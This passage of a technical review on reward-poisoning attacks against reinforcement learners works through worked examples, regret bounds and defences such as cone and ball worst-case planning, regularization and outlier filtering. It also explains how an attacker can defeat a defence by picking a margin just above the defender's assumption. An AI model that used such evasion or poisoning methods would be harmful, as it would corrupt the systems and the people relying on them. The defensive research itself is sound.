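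Noise added after the attack breaks the ties. In the three-action example, suppose the attack produces rewards of 7, 8 and 7 for A, B and C, and noise turns these into 7.05, 7.98 and 6.96. B now leads A by 0.93 and C by 1.02. The defender takes 0.93 to be the margin, treats only A as tied, and mixes A and B equally, just as it did when the attacker set C's reward to 6.99. If the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, the learner again gets 6.5 instead of 22/3.

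The default tolerance of 0.0001 for recognizing ties is only meant to absorb rounding errors, and random noise is usually far larger. When every reward has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the gap for a pair shifts by an amount with standard deviation

σ · ‖D(s, a)‖₂

where D(s, a) is the pair's direction in the cone. For the tied pair in the poisoned chain, the length of D is about 0.73, so a σ of 0.1 typically shifts the gap by about 0.07. Suppose a learner estimates each poisoned reward by averaging samples that have a standard deviation of 1. It would need over 50 million samples for each state-action pair to bring the typical shift down to 0.0001.

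With a tolerance of 0.1, the defence did better under noise added after the attack. In the noisy three-action table, the two gaps differ by 0.09, so the defender counts both A and C as tied and returns to the equal mix of all three actions. This confirms Banihashem and colleagues' explanation that noise added after the attack does harm because the defender misses some of the tied pairs.

The drawback is that the defender may also count pairs as tied when they aren't. Suppose the example has no noise and a fourth action with a true reward of 6.95. The attack doesn't change this action's reward, and its gap is 1.05, but a defender with a tolerance of 0.1 still counts it as tied. The learner then mixes all four actions and scores about 7.24 instead of 7.33. The higher tolerance could also lower the score in the simulations when there was no noise.

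Missing a tied pair can do more damage than including an extra one. An extra pair adds an unnecessary constraint to the linear program, which lowers the guaranteed minimum but keeps it valid. Missing a tied pair removes a constraint the guarantee depends on, and the learner's true score can then fall without limit as the attack grows. A defender who is unsure and cares about the worst case should therefore choose the larger tolerance. Banihashem and colleagues leave a systematic method for choosing it to future work. Based on the formula above, a defender who knows the noise level could set the tolerance for each pair in proportion to σ and the length of its D.

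### What the tests leave out

All the attacks in these simulations fit the defender's assumptions. The attacker minimizes Euclidean distance, knows the transition probabilities and makes no decoy edits. The noise tests relax this only by adding random errors, which aren't chosen to do harm. The simulations never give the learner an unpoisoned reward table, so they don't measure how often false alarms occur or how much they hurt the learner's performance. Each environment has only one set of true rewards and one target policy, which makes it hard to say how typical the recovered share of the loss is.

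The environments are also tiny, and the defender knows every transition probability exactly. A learner facing too many states to list uses function approximation, fitting a model, often a neural network, to estimate the values of states it may never have visited. The current defence can't be used there because it needs the occupancy measure of every neighbour of the target policy. Even in a small problem, errors in estimated transitions would distort the gaps and could hide tied pairs, much as noise added after the attack could.

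Both versions leave function approximation to future work. According to the 2023 article, the general approach of planning for the worst possible true rewards should remain useful, but researchers would first have to work out what the attack looks like in this setting.

Later studies with larger models haven't tested that expectation. Nika and colleagues experiment on a single-state problem, Navigation and the grid world, again with known transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use linear models to approximate deep reinforcement learning environments and predict which of them an attacker can exploit on a limited budget. Their predictions distinguish vulnerable environments from resistant ones, but only for learners without a special defence.

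The closest work to a neural version of the original defence is *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025), which was co-written by one of that defence's designers. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, to choose actions from a record of its past actions and rewards. During training, a separate learned attacker for each task falsifies a fraction of the rewards, and the transformer learns to predict the best action despite this. The transformer did better than standard algorithms for single-state problems, including some built to withstand corrupted rewards. The approach also worked on problems with several states and against attackers that adapt to the learner's behaviour.

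This method drops the central idea of the consistent set. The attackers try to minimize the learner's true return, with a penalty for exceeding a budget, but they don't promote a target policy, so there is no margin to infer and there are no ties to find. The transformer instead learns from examples how to act on falsified rewards, which requires clean training environments where the best actions are already known. A defender with only one suspicious table can't train this way.

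## Attackers who learn how the defence behaves

So far the attacker's margin has been a fixed quantity that the defender tries to bound. But an attacker who knows the assumed margin can defeat the defence by choosing a slightly larger one. The learner treats a table as poisoned only if its smallest gap is at most the assumed margin, so the attacker only needs to make every gap larger than that.

### Raising the margin

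In the three-action example, the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, and the target is B. Suppose the defender assumes a margin of at most 2.

| Attacker's margin | Rewards shown | Size of the edit | Learner's policy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 7 | 6.16 | Equal mix | 7.33 |
| Just above 2 | 6.67, 8.67, 6.67 | 6.98 | Always B | 3 |

When the attacker makes its edit 13% larger, the learner goes from full protection to none. Each extra unit of margin raises B's reward by 2/3 and lowers A's and C's by 1/3 each, which adds at most 0.82 to the size of the edit. Banihashem and colleagues leave the attacker's strategic choice of margins to future research.

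A finite assumed margin can still deter an attacker who will only make edits up to a certain size. In this example, an attacker willing to make an edit of size 10 can achieve a margin of at most about 5.7, so an assumed margin of 6 would stop it. But the defender can't calculate this threshold without knowing the true rewards and the largest edit the attacker is willing to make.

Setting no upper limit on the assumed margin removes the weakness, because even a very large gap then counts as a sign of an attack. The learner takes the margin from the table, mixes the three actions equally and scores 7.33 in both rows.

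A larger margin can still do some harm by creating more ties. In Nika and colleagues' original seven-action example, the other four rewards are 4, 6, 1 and 5. With a margin of 4, the attack lowers A and C to 6, which ties them with the action whose reward is already 6. The learner then mixes four actions and scores 7. With a margin of 31, all the non-target actions are tied, and the learner chooses among all seven at random and scores 5.43. That attack takes an edit of size 32 and still doesn't make B the learner's policy.

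The drawback of assuming an unlimited margin is a larger loss when the rewards are clean, as described earlier. This loss is greatest when the best action is most obvious.

### A game over many rounds

A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly could try to learn which margin to assume. Nika and colleagues model this as a game of T rounds. In each round:

1. The attacker picks a margin and the defender picks a defence parameter, here its guess at that margin. Each draws from its own current probabilities without seeing the other's choice.
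2. The environment produces a true reward table, which can differ from round to round. The transitions stay the same.
3. The attacker sees the true table and poisons it.
4. The defender sees the poisoned table and computes a policy from it, using the parameter it picked.
5. The defender learns the true score of that policy. The attacker learns the policy, the parameter and the defender's probabilities.
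6. Both update their probabilities.

The attacker has no limit on its edits. The framework also covers other attacks and defences with an adjustable parameter, such as the threshold above which a filter discards a data point as an outlier.

Nika and colleagues measure the defender's regret against the best single parameter in hindsight:

regret = max over θ of Σ ρₜ(θ) − E[ Σ ρₜ(θₜ) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

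Here ρₜ(θ) is the true score, in round t, of the policy that parameter θ would have produced, and θₜ is the parameter the defender picked. The defender's average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than T, but stays constant if regret grows in proportion to T.

The defender guesses the attacker's margin before seeing the table, which makes its task harder than necessary, at least against a least-cost attacker. The smallest gap in a table altered by such an attacker equals the margin, so a defender who waited for the table could use the exact margin every round, even if the attacker varied it. But the defender can't tell from the table whether an attack took place. Learning would be more useful for that decision, which has only two parameters to choose between, one for trusting the table and one for treating it as poisoned.

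### Learning from the score alone

The first algorithm, Exp3-DARP, uses a standard method called Exp3 to choose the parameter. It suits environments where the true rewards can change in any way from round to round.

Each parameter starts with a weight of 1. The defender usually picks parameters in proportion to their weights, but sometimes picks one uniformly at random so that it keeps trying them all. It then divides the resulting true score by the probability of picking that parameter, and raises the parameter's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the result. If the defender picks a parameter 5% of the time, this division multiplies its score by twenty, which makes up for the rounds in which the defender didn't try it.

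Randomizing matters because an opponent can exploit a predictable rule. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example from security games, in which a defender protects a set of targets. The defender relies only on how often each kind of attack has occurred, and an adversary designs a sequence of attacks that makes the defender's regret grow linearly.

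With D parameters and scores between 0 and 1, the regret of Exp3-DARP is at most of order √(T · D · ln D). Nika and colleagues also prove that no defence can guarantee better than order √(T · D) against every attack. The attack in their proof shows the learner the same table whatever the true rewards are, so the learner can find out only by trial and error which of two actions is slightly better on average. The dependence on √T remains even if the learner sees the full true table after every round, and the attacker's probabilities too.

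The lower bound therefore comes from an attack that destroys all the information in the table. A least-cost attack leaves a good deal of that information intact, so the bound doesn't show that a defender must do this badly against it.

### Faster learning with more feedback

The second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, can do better when each round's true rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. But it requires much more feedback. After every round, the defender must see the complete true reward table and the probabilities the attacker used to choose its margin.

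Since the defender knows the attack model, it can use the true table to work out what every guess would have scored against every margin. It averages these results over the rounds so far, and shifts probability towards the guesses that would do well if the attacker kept its latest probabilities. This prediction is accurate when the attacker changes its behaviour slowly, so the regret bound depends on how the attacker learns:

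| Attacker's behaviour | Order of the regret | Value for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same margin | log T | 9 |
| Learns with Hedge, which shifts probability towards margins that have worked | T^(1/4) | 10 |
| Learns with one of a family of methods that also predict the opponent's next move | T^(1/3) | 22 |
| Any (Exp3-DARP) | √T | 100 |

The last column leaves out constants and, in the last three rows, logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the rates compare. The proofs of the T^(1/4) and T^(1/3) rates assume the attacker uses a fixed step size that is smaller for larger T, so they don't cover an attacker that keeps making large changes to its probabilities. Nika and colleagues recommend Exp3-DARP for a defender who knows nothing about how the attacker learns.

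Few real defenders could get this feedback. A victim might eventually discover what an attacker did, but not the probabilities behind it.

### Why partial information is not enough

A defender who sees true scores might ignore the suspicious tables and learn only from past results. Nika and colleagues show that this can fail even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the true rewards of two actions are randomly either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1 in each round. Past results don't help predict the current round, so the learner earns 0.5 per round on average. A defender who uses the current table can see which action is better and earns 1 per round, so the regret over T rounds is T/2.

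In their second example, a defender uses the poisoned table and all past true rewards but doesn't know which attack model is in use. The true rewards of three actions are equally likely to be (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7). One attack model turns the first table into (0.5, 0.7, 0.3), and another turns the second into the same table, so the defender can't tell the two cases apart. If it knew the attack model, it could work out the true rewards and earn 0.7 every time.

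In the proof, the defender chooses between the first and third actions at random, and the stated regret is 0.55T. But 0.55 is what this defender earns per round, so its regret is 0.15T. Always taking the first action would earn 0.6 per round, for a regret of 0.1T. The regret is still linear in T, so the conclusion holds.

The comparison is severe because the benchmark is given the attack model used in every round. The example still shows how much the defence of Banihashem and colleagues depends on knowing the attack model. The first edit is the least-cost attack with a margin of 0.2. The second isn't a least-cost attack for any margin, because it lowers the third action's reward further than necessary. A defender who assumes Euclidean distance would mix the first two actions equally and expect at least 0.6. It would get 0.6 in the first case but only 0.4 in the second.

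### The experiment in Navigation

Nika and colleagues test both algorithms in Navigation, the environment with nine states and two actions. The attacker and the defender choose from the same 20 values, which run from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The attacker uses its own learning algorithm and mainly tries to bring the learner close to the target policy, giving the size of its edit a weight of only 0.01.

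The comparison for Exp3-DARP includes three other learners:

- one with no defence, which always adopts the target policy;
- one with a fixed guess of 0.5;
- "naive Exp3", which ignores the tables and applies Exp3 directly to the 2⁹ = 512 deterministic policies.

Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew linearly for the learner with no defence and for the one with a fixed guess. Naive Exp3's regret began to level off only late, while Exp3-DARP's did so much sooner. The theory predicts such a difference, since √(T · D · ln D) is about 770 for Exp3-DARP's 20 parameters and 5,650 for naive Exp3's 512 policies. In the grid world, naive Exp3 would have to choose among about 69 billion policies, so Nika and colleagues didn't run it. They also left it out of the seven-action test, where it would have had the advantage because it had only seven options to try, compared with 20 for Exp3-DARP.

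In a separate test with randomly drawn rewards, OMDUCB-DARP settled on a good strategy within 100 rounds.

The "adversarial" rewards in the main test are fairly mild. Nika and colleagues start with the best policy for the original rewards and, for each of its neighbours, apply the smallest change to the rewards that makes that neighbour optimal. All the true reward tables are therefore variations on one table. The attacker also can't choose a margin outside the defender's range, which rules out the evasion described at the start of this section. Nika and colleagues don't compare their defence with the simplest alternative, a defender who assumes an unlimited margin and reads the real margin from the reward table.

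The fixed guess of 0.5 does badly partly because this defence treats its parameter as the exact margin instead of an upper bound, so a guess that is too high contradicts the table.

This explains the Navigation results but not the seven-action test, where overestimates did no harm, as one would expect from an upper bound. Nika and colleagues don't say which policy their program returns when no true rewards fit the guess.

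### Does the learner ever see its true score?

Both algorithms need a true score after every round, which the learner in the 2021 preprint by Banihashem and colleagues never gets.

Access to true scores changes the problem a great deal. A learner that sees 7, 8 and 7 and takes B expects to score 8. If it then finds that it scored 3, it knows the table was false. In the four-state chain, the target policy has a poisoned score of 0.11 and an alignment of −0.43. A learner that follows it once and observes a true score of −0.42 can solve

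0.11 − 0.43 · α = −0.42

which gives α ≈ 1.23, the unknown multiplier, and with it the whole true reward table. With k tied pairs, the exact true scores of k suitable policies are enough. The defence policy would be a poor choice for this purpose in the chain, because its true score doesn't depend on the multiplier.

The game remains difficult because the true rewards and the multipliers can change every round. If the true rewards stayed the same, such a learner could soon stop defending itself and optimize them.

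True scores are plausibly available when there is a second, slower measurement that the attacker can't reach. For instance, a shop might train its recommendation system on reported clicks, then count the money it actually took at the end of the month. If the attacker can also falsify that measurement, the regret bounds no longer apply, because Exp3-DARP would favour whichever parameter the attacker made look good.

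The assumption is more natural when the attacker tampers with something other than rewards. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) study attackers who change what the learner observes about its current state but leave its rewards alone. The learner trains a set of policies in advance, kept small as in the work of Nika and colleagues, then uses an Exp3-style method to choose among them according to the rewards it collects. Liu, Deng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against the best of all possible policies with a bound polynomial in the size of the problem.

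The transformer of Sasnauskas and colleagues needs no true scores after training. They train it against learned attackers, aiming for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

### When the defender commits first

Nika and colleagues model a game in which both sides choose at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy first and the other responds. This order fits a defender whose method is public, and Nika and colleagues name the Stackelberg version as a direction for future work.

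The attacker has more information when responding second, but the defender can benefit from committing first if that makes an attack not worth the effort. Suppose the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, and the defender can either trust the table or defend with an unlimited assumed margin. The attacker gains only if the learner adopts the policy of always taking B, and this gain is worth twice the effort of the edit.

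| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the table | 10 | 3 |
| Defend | 9.5 | 7.33 |

If both choose at the same time, the defender trusts the table half the time in equilibrium, and the attacker attacks in about 10% of rounds. The defender then averages 9.28. If the defender instead commits publicly to trusting the table slightly less than half the time, attacking would lower the attacker's average payoff. The attacker therefore doesn't attack, and the defender averages almost 9.75.

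Regret doesn't measure this difference because it holds the attacks fixed, which leaves out the benefit of preventing attacks with a different strategy. At the simultaneous equilibrium, either fixed choice would also have averaged 9.28 against the attacks that took place, so the defender's regret is zero. To find the right commitment, though, the defender needs to know what the attacker gives up to attack and what it gains.

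McMahan and colleagues analyse a broader set of attacks, in which the attacker can change the state or the learner's observations, actions or rewards. The learner commits to a policy first, choosing the one that scores highest when the attacker makes its best response. Finding even an approximately best policy is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. If it can't, and there are a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible rewards, the learner can find the best policy in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. In each state, it computes how the attacker would respond to each action and picks the action with the best outcome.

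In their 10-by-10 grid, the best undefended route to the goal scores 3. Attacks from two unmonitored corners reduce this to 0, −100 or −160, depending on what the attacker can change. The defended policy takes a route between the two corners and still scores 3.

McMahan and colleagues score the learner by the rewards it receives after manipulation, so their approach doesn't solve the problem of hidden true rewards. They would count a reward of 8 as the learner's actual gain even if an attacker had faked it to make a harmful action look good. Their grid experiment also includes no attacks on rewards.

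Other commit-first work concerns federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and some may send malicious updates. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) have the server commit first and prepare for several types of attacker without knowing which it faces. A similar approach could suit a defender who is unsure of the attacker's cost function, but neither paper covers poisoned reward tables. The commit-first game over margins that Nika and colleagues proposed remains open.

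## Assuming a limit on the change instead of a least-cost attacker

A defender who doesn't know how an attacker chooses its edits may still know roughly how large they can be, perhaps because the attacker can reach only part of the data. The defender can then assume a limit on the change, called a change budget. Attackers with a change budget and least-cost attackers are both sometimes called "bounded", but an attacker with a change budget can make any edits within a fixed limit, for any purpose, whereas a least-cost attacker has no fixed limit but changes the rewards only as much as its goal requires.

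An attack can satisfy the least-cost assumption and still far exceed an assumed limit on the change. Turning true rewards of 1007, −1992 and 1007 into 7, 8 and 7 is a least-cost attack, but the change has a Euclidean norm of about 2,449. Banihashem and colleagues note that earlier defences usually assume a limit on the change and an attacker with no particular target policy. They consider least cost a natural assumption for a strategic attacker.

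### A cone and a ball

If the defender knows only that the Euclidean size of the change is at most b, the possible true reward tables form a ball of radius b centred on the poisoned table. This limits the size of the change but not its direction. The least-cost assumption leads instead to a cone with the poisoned table at its tip, which restricts only the direction.

In the three-action example, the attack on rewards of 10, 3 and 9 has size √38, or about 6.16. If the defender somehow knows this figure, the ball contains the true rewards, which lie on its surface. It also contains rewards of 4, 4 and 4, which the cone excludes. If those were the true rewards, the attacker would have raised A and C by 3 each, although it wanted them to look worse than B.

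The ball requires less knowledge than the cone. The defender only needs a plausible value for b, and doesn't have to identify the target policy, estimate the margin or find tied pairs.

### The worst case over a ball

Write the true reward as R = R̂ − Δ, where Δ is the amount by which the table overstates each reward. A policy with occupancy measure ψ has the true score

ρ(π) = ⟨ψ, R̂⟩ − ⟨ψ, Δ⟩

The worst case makes ⟨ψ, Δ⟩ as large as possible while keeping ‖Δ‖₂ at or below b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨ψ, Δ⟩ is at most b · ‖ψ‖₂, and it reaches this value when Δ = b · ψ / ‖ψ‖₂. The lowest score over the ball is therefore

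ρ̂(π) − b · ‖ψ‖₂

In the worst case, the true rewards fall furthest below those in the table on the pairs the policy uses most. If the budget is measured in another p-norm, Hölder's inequality gives the same result with the dual norm ‖ψ‖_q in place of ‖ψ‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove this formula for any reward table with a known limit on its error in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*.

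The choice of norm strongly affects what the learner does. In the next table, the defender knows the exact size of the attack on 10, 3 and 9, measured in three ways.

| What the budget limits | Budget | Penalty on a policy | Best policy for 7, 8, 7 | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each single reward | 5 | 5 | Always B | 3 |
| Euclidean distance | 6.16 | 6.16 · ‖ψ‖₂ | B 40%, A and C 30% each | 3.81 |
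| Sum of absolute changes | 10 | 10 · largest entry of ψ | Equal split | 4 |

If the limit applies to each reward separately, the dual norm is the sum of the entries of ψ, which is 1 for every policy. Every policy then loses the same amount in the worst case, so the attacker's ranking doesn't change and the defender plays the target policy. The guarantee of 3 is correct, since B's true reward is 3, but the learner gains no protection.

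This changes if the limit differs between rewards. The penalty is then the average limit over the pairs the policy uses, weighted by the time it spends on each. If the attacker can change B's reward by up to 5 but A's and C's by only 3, always taking A guarantees 4 and always taking B guarantees 3. A defender who knows which rewards come from a trusted source can use this.

Under a Euclidean budget, an adversary can change a policy's average reward less if the policy divides its time among many state-action pairs, because the adversary has to spread its budget across them too. The norm ‖ψ‖₂ is 1 for a policy that spends all its time on one pair and 1/√n for one that divides its time evenly among n pairs.

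### The three actions with a Euclidean budget

The best policy for 7, 8 and 7 is easiest to find from the adversary's side. Gadot and colleagues show that the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter when the set of rewards is convex. One can therefore look for the true rewards in the ball whose best action is worth least. An adversary with this aim lowers all three rewards to a common level c, and uses the whole budget to do so:

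2 · (7 − c)² + (8 − c)² = 38

This gives c ≈ 3.81, with cuts of 3.19 for A and C and 4.19 for B. In the worst case the cuts are proportional to the policy's probabilities, so the learner takes A and C with a probability of about 0.30 each and B with a probability of about 0.40. This policy guarantees a score of c.

The next table compares this policy with others, under both assumptions and under the true rewards.

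| Policy | Lowest score in the ball | Lowest score in the cone | Score when the truth is 10, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B (the target) | 1.84 | −∞ | 3 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 3.81 | −∞ | 6.92 |
| Equal split | 3.77 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Always A | 0.84 | 7 | 10 |

The least-cost assumption raises the best guarantee from 3.81 to 7.33 by ruling out attacks that make A and C look better than they are. A defender who also assumes the budget still splits its choices equally and is still guaranteed 7.33, unless the budget is below about 0.82.

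The equal split is only 0.03 short of the best guarantee for the ball, so in this example the defender could adopt it and lose almost nothing if the least-cost assumption were false. The gap is this small partly by luck. In the original seven-action example, the best policy for the same budget guarantees 4.04 and sometimes takes the actions with rewards of 6 and 5, which the least-cost defence never takes.

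When actions affect the next state, the transitions limit how evenly the learner can spread its time over state-action pairs. In the four-state chain, the attack has a Euclidean size of 0.90. The target policy spends 79% of its time on one pair, going right in state 4, which gives ‖ψ‖₂ = 0.80 and a lowest score of −0.61 over the ball. The least-cost defence policy spreads its time over several pairs, which lowers the norm to 0.55. Its lowest score is −0.46, far below the 0.03 it guarantees against a least-cost attacker. The best policy for the ball may differ from both. Finding it is a convex problem, because the Bellman flow constraints are linear and the norm is convex.

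### When the assumption is wrong

The decoy attack described earlier turns true rewards of 10, 3, 9 and 0 into 6.99, 8, 6.99 and 7, and the least-cost defence earns only 1.5 against it. A defender who assumes the rewards changed by a Euclidean distance of at most 9.33, which is the true size of the change, takes B 29% of the time and each of the others about 24%. This policy guarantees a reward of at least 2.60 under that assumption, and here it earns 5.36.

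The policy computed from the ball is also less sensitive to small changes in the observed rewards. If C's observed reward in the three-action example is 6.99 instead of 7, the policy barely changes, because its calculation doesn't depend on exact ties.

If the attack exceeds the budget, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the excess. Each extra unit of change can lower the score by at most ‖ψ‖₂, which is 0.58 for the policy above. An attack of size 7 instead of 6.16 could therefore push its score about half a point below the guaranteed 3.81. The loss is far greater under a very large attack, because the policy takes B more often than A or C. When the true rewards are 1007, −1992 and 1007, it scores about −182, while the equal split still scores 7.33.

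Raising the limit b to be safe eventually makes the learner ignore the rewards. As b grows, the penalty outweighs the poisoned score, and the learner moves towards whichever policy spreads its time most evenly. Gadot and colleagues suggest inferring the limit from experience, but leave this for future work. This would be hard here, since a single poisoned table contains no direct evidence of how much the attacker changed it.

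### Regularization as protection against wrong rewards

The formula for the ball has the form of regularization, a common technique in which the learner maximizes its score minus a penalty on some feature of its policy. Practitioners mostly use it to stabilize learning or keep the learner exploring. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that planning for the worst rewards in a set is equivalent to planning with a suitable penalty. If the rewards in state s can be wrong by a Euclidean distance of up to α, the penalty on each visit to s is α times the Euclidean norm of the action probabilities there.

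The equivalence makes planning much faster. In a 5-by-5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues found a plan in 0.03 seconds using the penalty, compared with 119 seconds when solving for the worst case at every step.

Their sets are rectangular, so each state has its own limit and the adversary can use up all of them at once. In a grid world with 18 states and a limit of 1 in each, the total change can reach √18, or about 4.2. An attacker with one overall budget has to divide it between states, which standard step-by-step planning can't represent. According to Gadot and colleagues, that method solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing the ball of changes the budget allows, and this set can be much larger than the ball. They train the policy by gradient ascent instead.

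In their test on a small problem, the rewards varied at random around the given table, with correlated errors. The policy trained with one overall limit did better in the worst 5% of cases than the one trained with a limit per state, and was less sensitive to the size of the limit. In two simulated control tasks, it also outperformed a standard learner when the rewards moved far from the training rewards. None of these changes to the rewards was designed to install a target policy.

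Other regularizers protect against sets of other shapes. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the set for a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of a reference policy. With a uniform reference, the set contains every true reward for which

average over actions of exp( β · (shown reward − true reward) ) ≤ 1

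where a smaller β means a stronger penalty. An adversary under this constraint has to raise some rewards in order to lower others by much. At the optimum, the actions the learner uses all have the same worst-case reward, as they did at the level c above.

This set never includes the true rewards behind a Euclidean least-cost attack on a single state, however strong the penalty. Such an attack leaves the sum of the rewards unchanged, so the differences in the formula average zero. Because the exponential function is convex, the average of their exponentials is above 1 if any reward has changed. For the table 7, 8, 7 and β = 1, the regularized learner takes B 58% of the time, with a nominal guarantee of 7.45. If the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, it earns 5.76, which is below the guarantee but better than the 3 from always taking B. A stronger penalty would bring the learner closer to the equal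 split. Regularization can therefore reduce the damage from poisoning even when its guarantee doesn't apply.

Penalties on action probabilities do not account for how often the learner visits each state. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for visiting many states evenly, and proves that using it also solves a worst-case problem over a set of possible rewards. When the bonus is weak, the set limits how far the expected reward in any single state can fall. As the bonus grows, the set expands towards one that limits the average fall over all states.

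They also prove that penalties of this kind can't in general reproduce planning for the worst transitions. The problem is much harder if the attacker may have falsified the transitions too. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that even finding the worst case for one given policy is strongly NP-hard for general convex sets of transitions.

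A ball of rewards also contains many tables that differ without affecting any decision. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep one table from each family of tables that differ only in this way. They prove that this leaves the best worst-case return unchanged, provided the shift is zero, and their learners reached higher returns in fewer training steps. The gain comes from the adversary, which learns by trial and error, no longer searching among equivalent rewards. A defender with a small table does not need this, since the dual-norm formula gives the worst case directly.

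### Sets based on an imperfect reward

A reward can also be wrong because its designer failed to express what they wanted. The learner then has a proxy reward, which stands in for the true one, and again has to work out what the true reward could be.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, assuming that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. The learner uses the proxy to infer a probability distribution over true rewards, and avoids states whose reward remains very uncertain. For instance, if the designer trained a robot on grass and paths, the proxy carries little information about lava.

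Like the least-cost defence, inverse reward design treats the observed rewards as someone's choice and uses the purpose of that choice to infer the true rewards. But it assumes a designer who picked rewards whose best policy is good, while an attacker picks rewards that make the target policy best, however bad it is. A learner that applied inverse reward design to 7, 8 and 7 would therefore take the table as evidence that B is a good action.

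Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. They reject a limit on the error of each reward because, in realistic cases, a proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in some states. Assuming a correlation allows such errors in states that the reference policy rarely or never visits. As a remedy, they penalize the difference between the learner's occupancy measure and that of the reference policy.

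Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn this premise into a max-min problem over all rewards with the given correlation. After rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case score of a policy is

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

where m is the policy's score under the proxy. The term χ² is the sum of ψ²/ψ_ref over all pairs, minus 1, and measures how far the policy's occupancy ψ is from the reference policy's ψ_ref. The formula covers only policies that stay on pairs the reference policy visits. On any other pair, the correlation implies nothing and the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

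In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic response, their policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with the earlier penalty. The method requires a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose one. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values in each task and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

The premise can fail under a targeted attack. With a reference policy that takes A, B and C equally often, the correlation between the shown rewards 7, 8, 7 and the true rewards 10, 3, 9 is about −0.99. A defender who assumes a positive correlation, however small, would always take B. The formula's penalty for always taking B is zero, because a positive correlation with the shown rewards implies that B is better than average, whatever the difference between A and C.

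A defender may also have probabilities for the true rewards instead of a set. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lets an adversary distort these probabilities at a price, and replaces each uncertain reward r with

−β · log( average of exp(−r/β) )

This value is never more than the average reward, and a smaller β makes it more pessimistic. If B is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3, its average is 5.5, but with β = 1 it counts as only 3.69. The learner would then prefer A or C if it trusted their displayed rewards of 7. This result depends on the defender assigning a non-negligible probability to B's reward being false.

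## Detecting and removing altered rewards

Planning for the worst case leaves the altered rewards in place, whether the possible true rewards form a cone or a ball. Detection identifies the altered rewards so that the learner can discard or correct them before it plans. When detection succeeds, the learner can do much better than with the worst-case defence. In the three-action example, it would earn 10 instead of 22/3.

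A defender needs something to compare a reward with to recognize that it was altered, such as rewards known to be clean, repeated measurements of the same reward, or knowledge of what rewards in the environment normally look like. The learner that Banihashem and colleagues study has only one reward table, with no clean sample or repeated measurements, and their set-up doesn't assume that true rewards follow any pattern.

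### Why a single table is hard to check

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that a learner can't overcome corrupted rewards without assuming something about the corruption. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible situation with one that looks the same to the learner but has the true rewards reversed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the learner sees 7, 8 and 7 for actions A, B and C. These may be the true rewards, or the true rewards may be 3, 2 and 3, with the corruption turning every reward r into 10 − r. The learner acts the same way in both cases because it sees the same rewards, but B is the best action in the first case and the worst in the second. The learner's scores in the two cases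 always add up to 10, so raising one lowers the other.

A learner can do badly even when few of its rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues construct problems with n states in which at most two rewards are false and the learner can go to any state and stay there. The state that looks best may have the lowest true reward, 1/n, while a state that looks worst has the highest, 1. A learner that treats the observed rewards as true then earns 1 − 1/n less per step than it could, or 0.83 less with six states. A Bayesian learner that allows for corruption loses just as much under almost any prior beliefs.

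A defender can narrow down the possible true rewards by assuming that the attacker changed them only as much as needed to make the learner adopt the target policy. If the change is measured by Euclidean distance, this assumption rules out true rewards of 3, 2 and 3, for example, because the smallest such change leaves the sum of the rewards the same.

### Filtering out unusual rewards

In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) use an outlier filter to protect a deep reinforcement learner that controls a radio transmitter and a surface that reflects its signal. The reward is the data rate. The attacker waits until the learner is doing well, then reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it.

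1. Collect the first 10 rewards, which it assumes are clean, and compute their mean and standard deviation.
2. Clip each new reward to the range from −2 to 2.
3. Accept the reward if it is within a set number of standard deviations of the mean, normally two, and discard it otherwise.
4. Update the mean and standard deviation with the accepted rewards.

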